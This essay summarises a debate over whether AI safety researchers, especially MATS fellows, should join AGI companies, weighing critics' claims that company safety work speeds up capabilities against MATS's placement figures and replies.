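Some critics advise people never to work at a company that is trying to build AGI, even on safety. They argue that these companies mainly make AI more powerful, and that none of them has a workable plan for aligning systems smarter than people. In their view, most of the companies' safety research makes further development easier or provides an excuse for it. For example, RLHF helped turn language models into marketable chatbots, and companies can use tests of dangerous abilities as targets when improving their models.

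The critics question whether people should join AI companies in order to warn the public about dangerous systems or make the companies more careful. They say companies may keep the most important information from junior staff. An employee can usually give such a warning only once, and may wait too long for an unmistakable sign of danger. Many people who wanted to make OpenAI more careful have left. The critics would rather see newcomers work on policy and technical governance, or at organizations such as METR, Redwood and ARC.

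One critic claimed that most companies use their safety teams mainly to reassure the public. An interpretability researcher replied that this was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and fairly false of OpenAI. The researcher thought that how much good a team does depends a lot on whether it looks for useful work that the company won't resist or just follows the company's incentives. Useful work sometimes matches those incentives, since no company wants its product to help a bioterrorist. The critic answered that the teams might be wonderful in themselves while the company used their research mostly for other purposes.

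The researcher who was pessimistic about alignment theory also doubted that interpretability has done much to make AI more capable. Knowing every detail of how a network works is a bit like befriending random citizens to learn how to run an economy. You would learn something, but you would learn more by studying interest rates. He thought it was hard to advance a field by accident when a hundred smart, well-funded people were trying to do it on purpose. This argument is weaker for RLHF, which did improve products.

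Some defenders of MATS argue that it improves the ratio of people making AI more capable to people working on safety. Suppose there are 10,000 in the first group and 1,000 in the second, and MATS adds 500 to each. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the fellows work on making AI more capable. But that group has still grown by 500, and if the main concern is how soon dangerous AI arrives, the better ratio may not matter much.

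A MATS staff member guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but thought 10 was also reasonable. MATS's figures suggest that, out of nine alumni, eight work on safety and one on capabilities. If the ratio is 10, the eight would do 80 times as much good as the one does harm.

Suppose, though, that the critics are right about seven of the eight safety researchers, and their work speeds up AI as much as capabilities work does. If the remaining safety researcher makes up for 10 capabilities researchers and the others do as much harm as eight, MATS still does more good than harm. If a safety researcher makes up for only five, MATS does more harm than good. The result depends on the research's effects once a company has it, which placement figures don't measure. A study could follow a sample of company safety papers and record whether each one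 led to a safer model, a more capable one or neither.

### Judging one's own employer

The critic of MATS's motivation ratings accepted that company mentors cared about doing good, but questioned whether they could fairly assess the decision to work at a company when their jobs depended on believing it wasn't harmful. MATS replied that it had talked with many mentors and fellows, and that it was wrong to see company safety researchers as unconcerned about their impact. This reply didn't address his concern that their jobs might bias their judgment.

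MATS was sympathetic to the worry that well-intentioned researchers might change their values after joining a company, or find it hard to raise the alarm. It planned a workshop on safety culture at the companies for that summer. MATS benefits when companies hire its fellows, since it reports those jobs as successes.

The critics have interests too. Nonprofits compete with companies for the same researchers, and someone who has turned down a company salary may want to believe the decision was right. People who admit something inconvenient are therefore worth particular attention. Nanda said he was less sure that control research needed a company, and Wasil said some fellows should join one. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* was written by someone who works on interpretability and was still surprised by how convincing Casper's criticism was.

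Fellows may be easier to influence if they haven't thought much about the risks themselves. One critic claimed that by the end of a program, half of MATS's fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS said this didn't match its experience. It accepted that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, but considered this an improvement. Someone who had been a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts said that a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about the risk, but most were very concerned.

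Individual judgment might not matter much if market pressure determines what companies do. A reader of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* observed that the leaders and early employees of many AI companies had started out very worried about safety. If they slow down now, investors may replace them or competitors may overtake them. Another reader replied that these leaders would still accept a way to keep AI under control, since they would be among the victims if control were lost. Dai wasn't sure how much of the conflict came from mistakes and how much from opposing interests.

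MATS could find out whether working at a company changes people's opinions of it. It could ask fellows how valuable they think company safety research is before the program and again two years into a job, then compare people who first gave similar answers but went to different employers. It would also have to ask people who had left the companies, although their answers could be biased against the companies because unhappy staff are more likely to leave.
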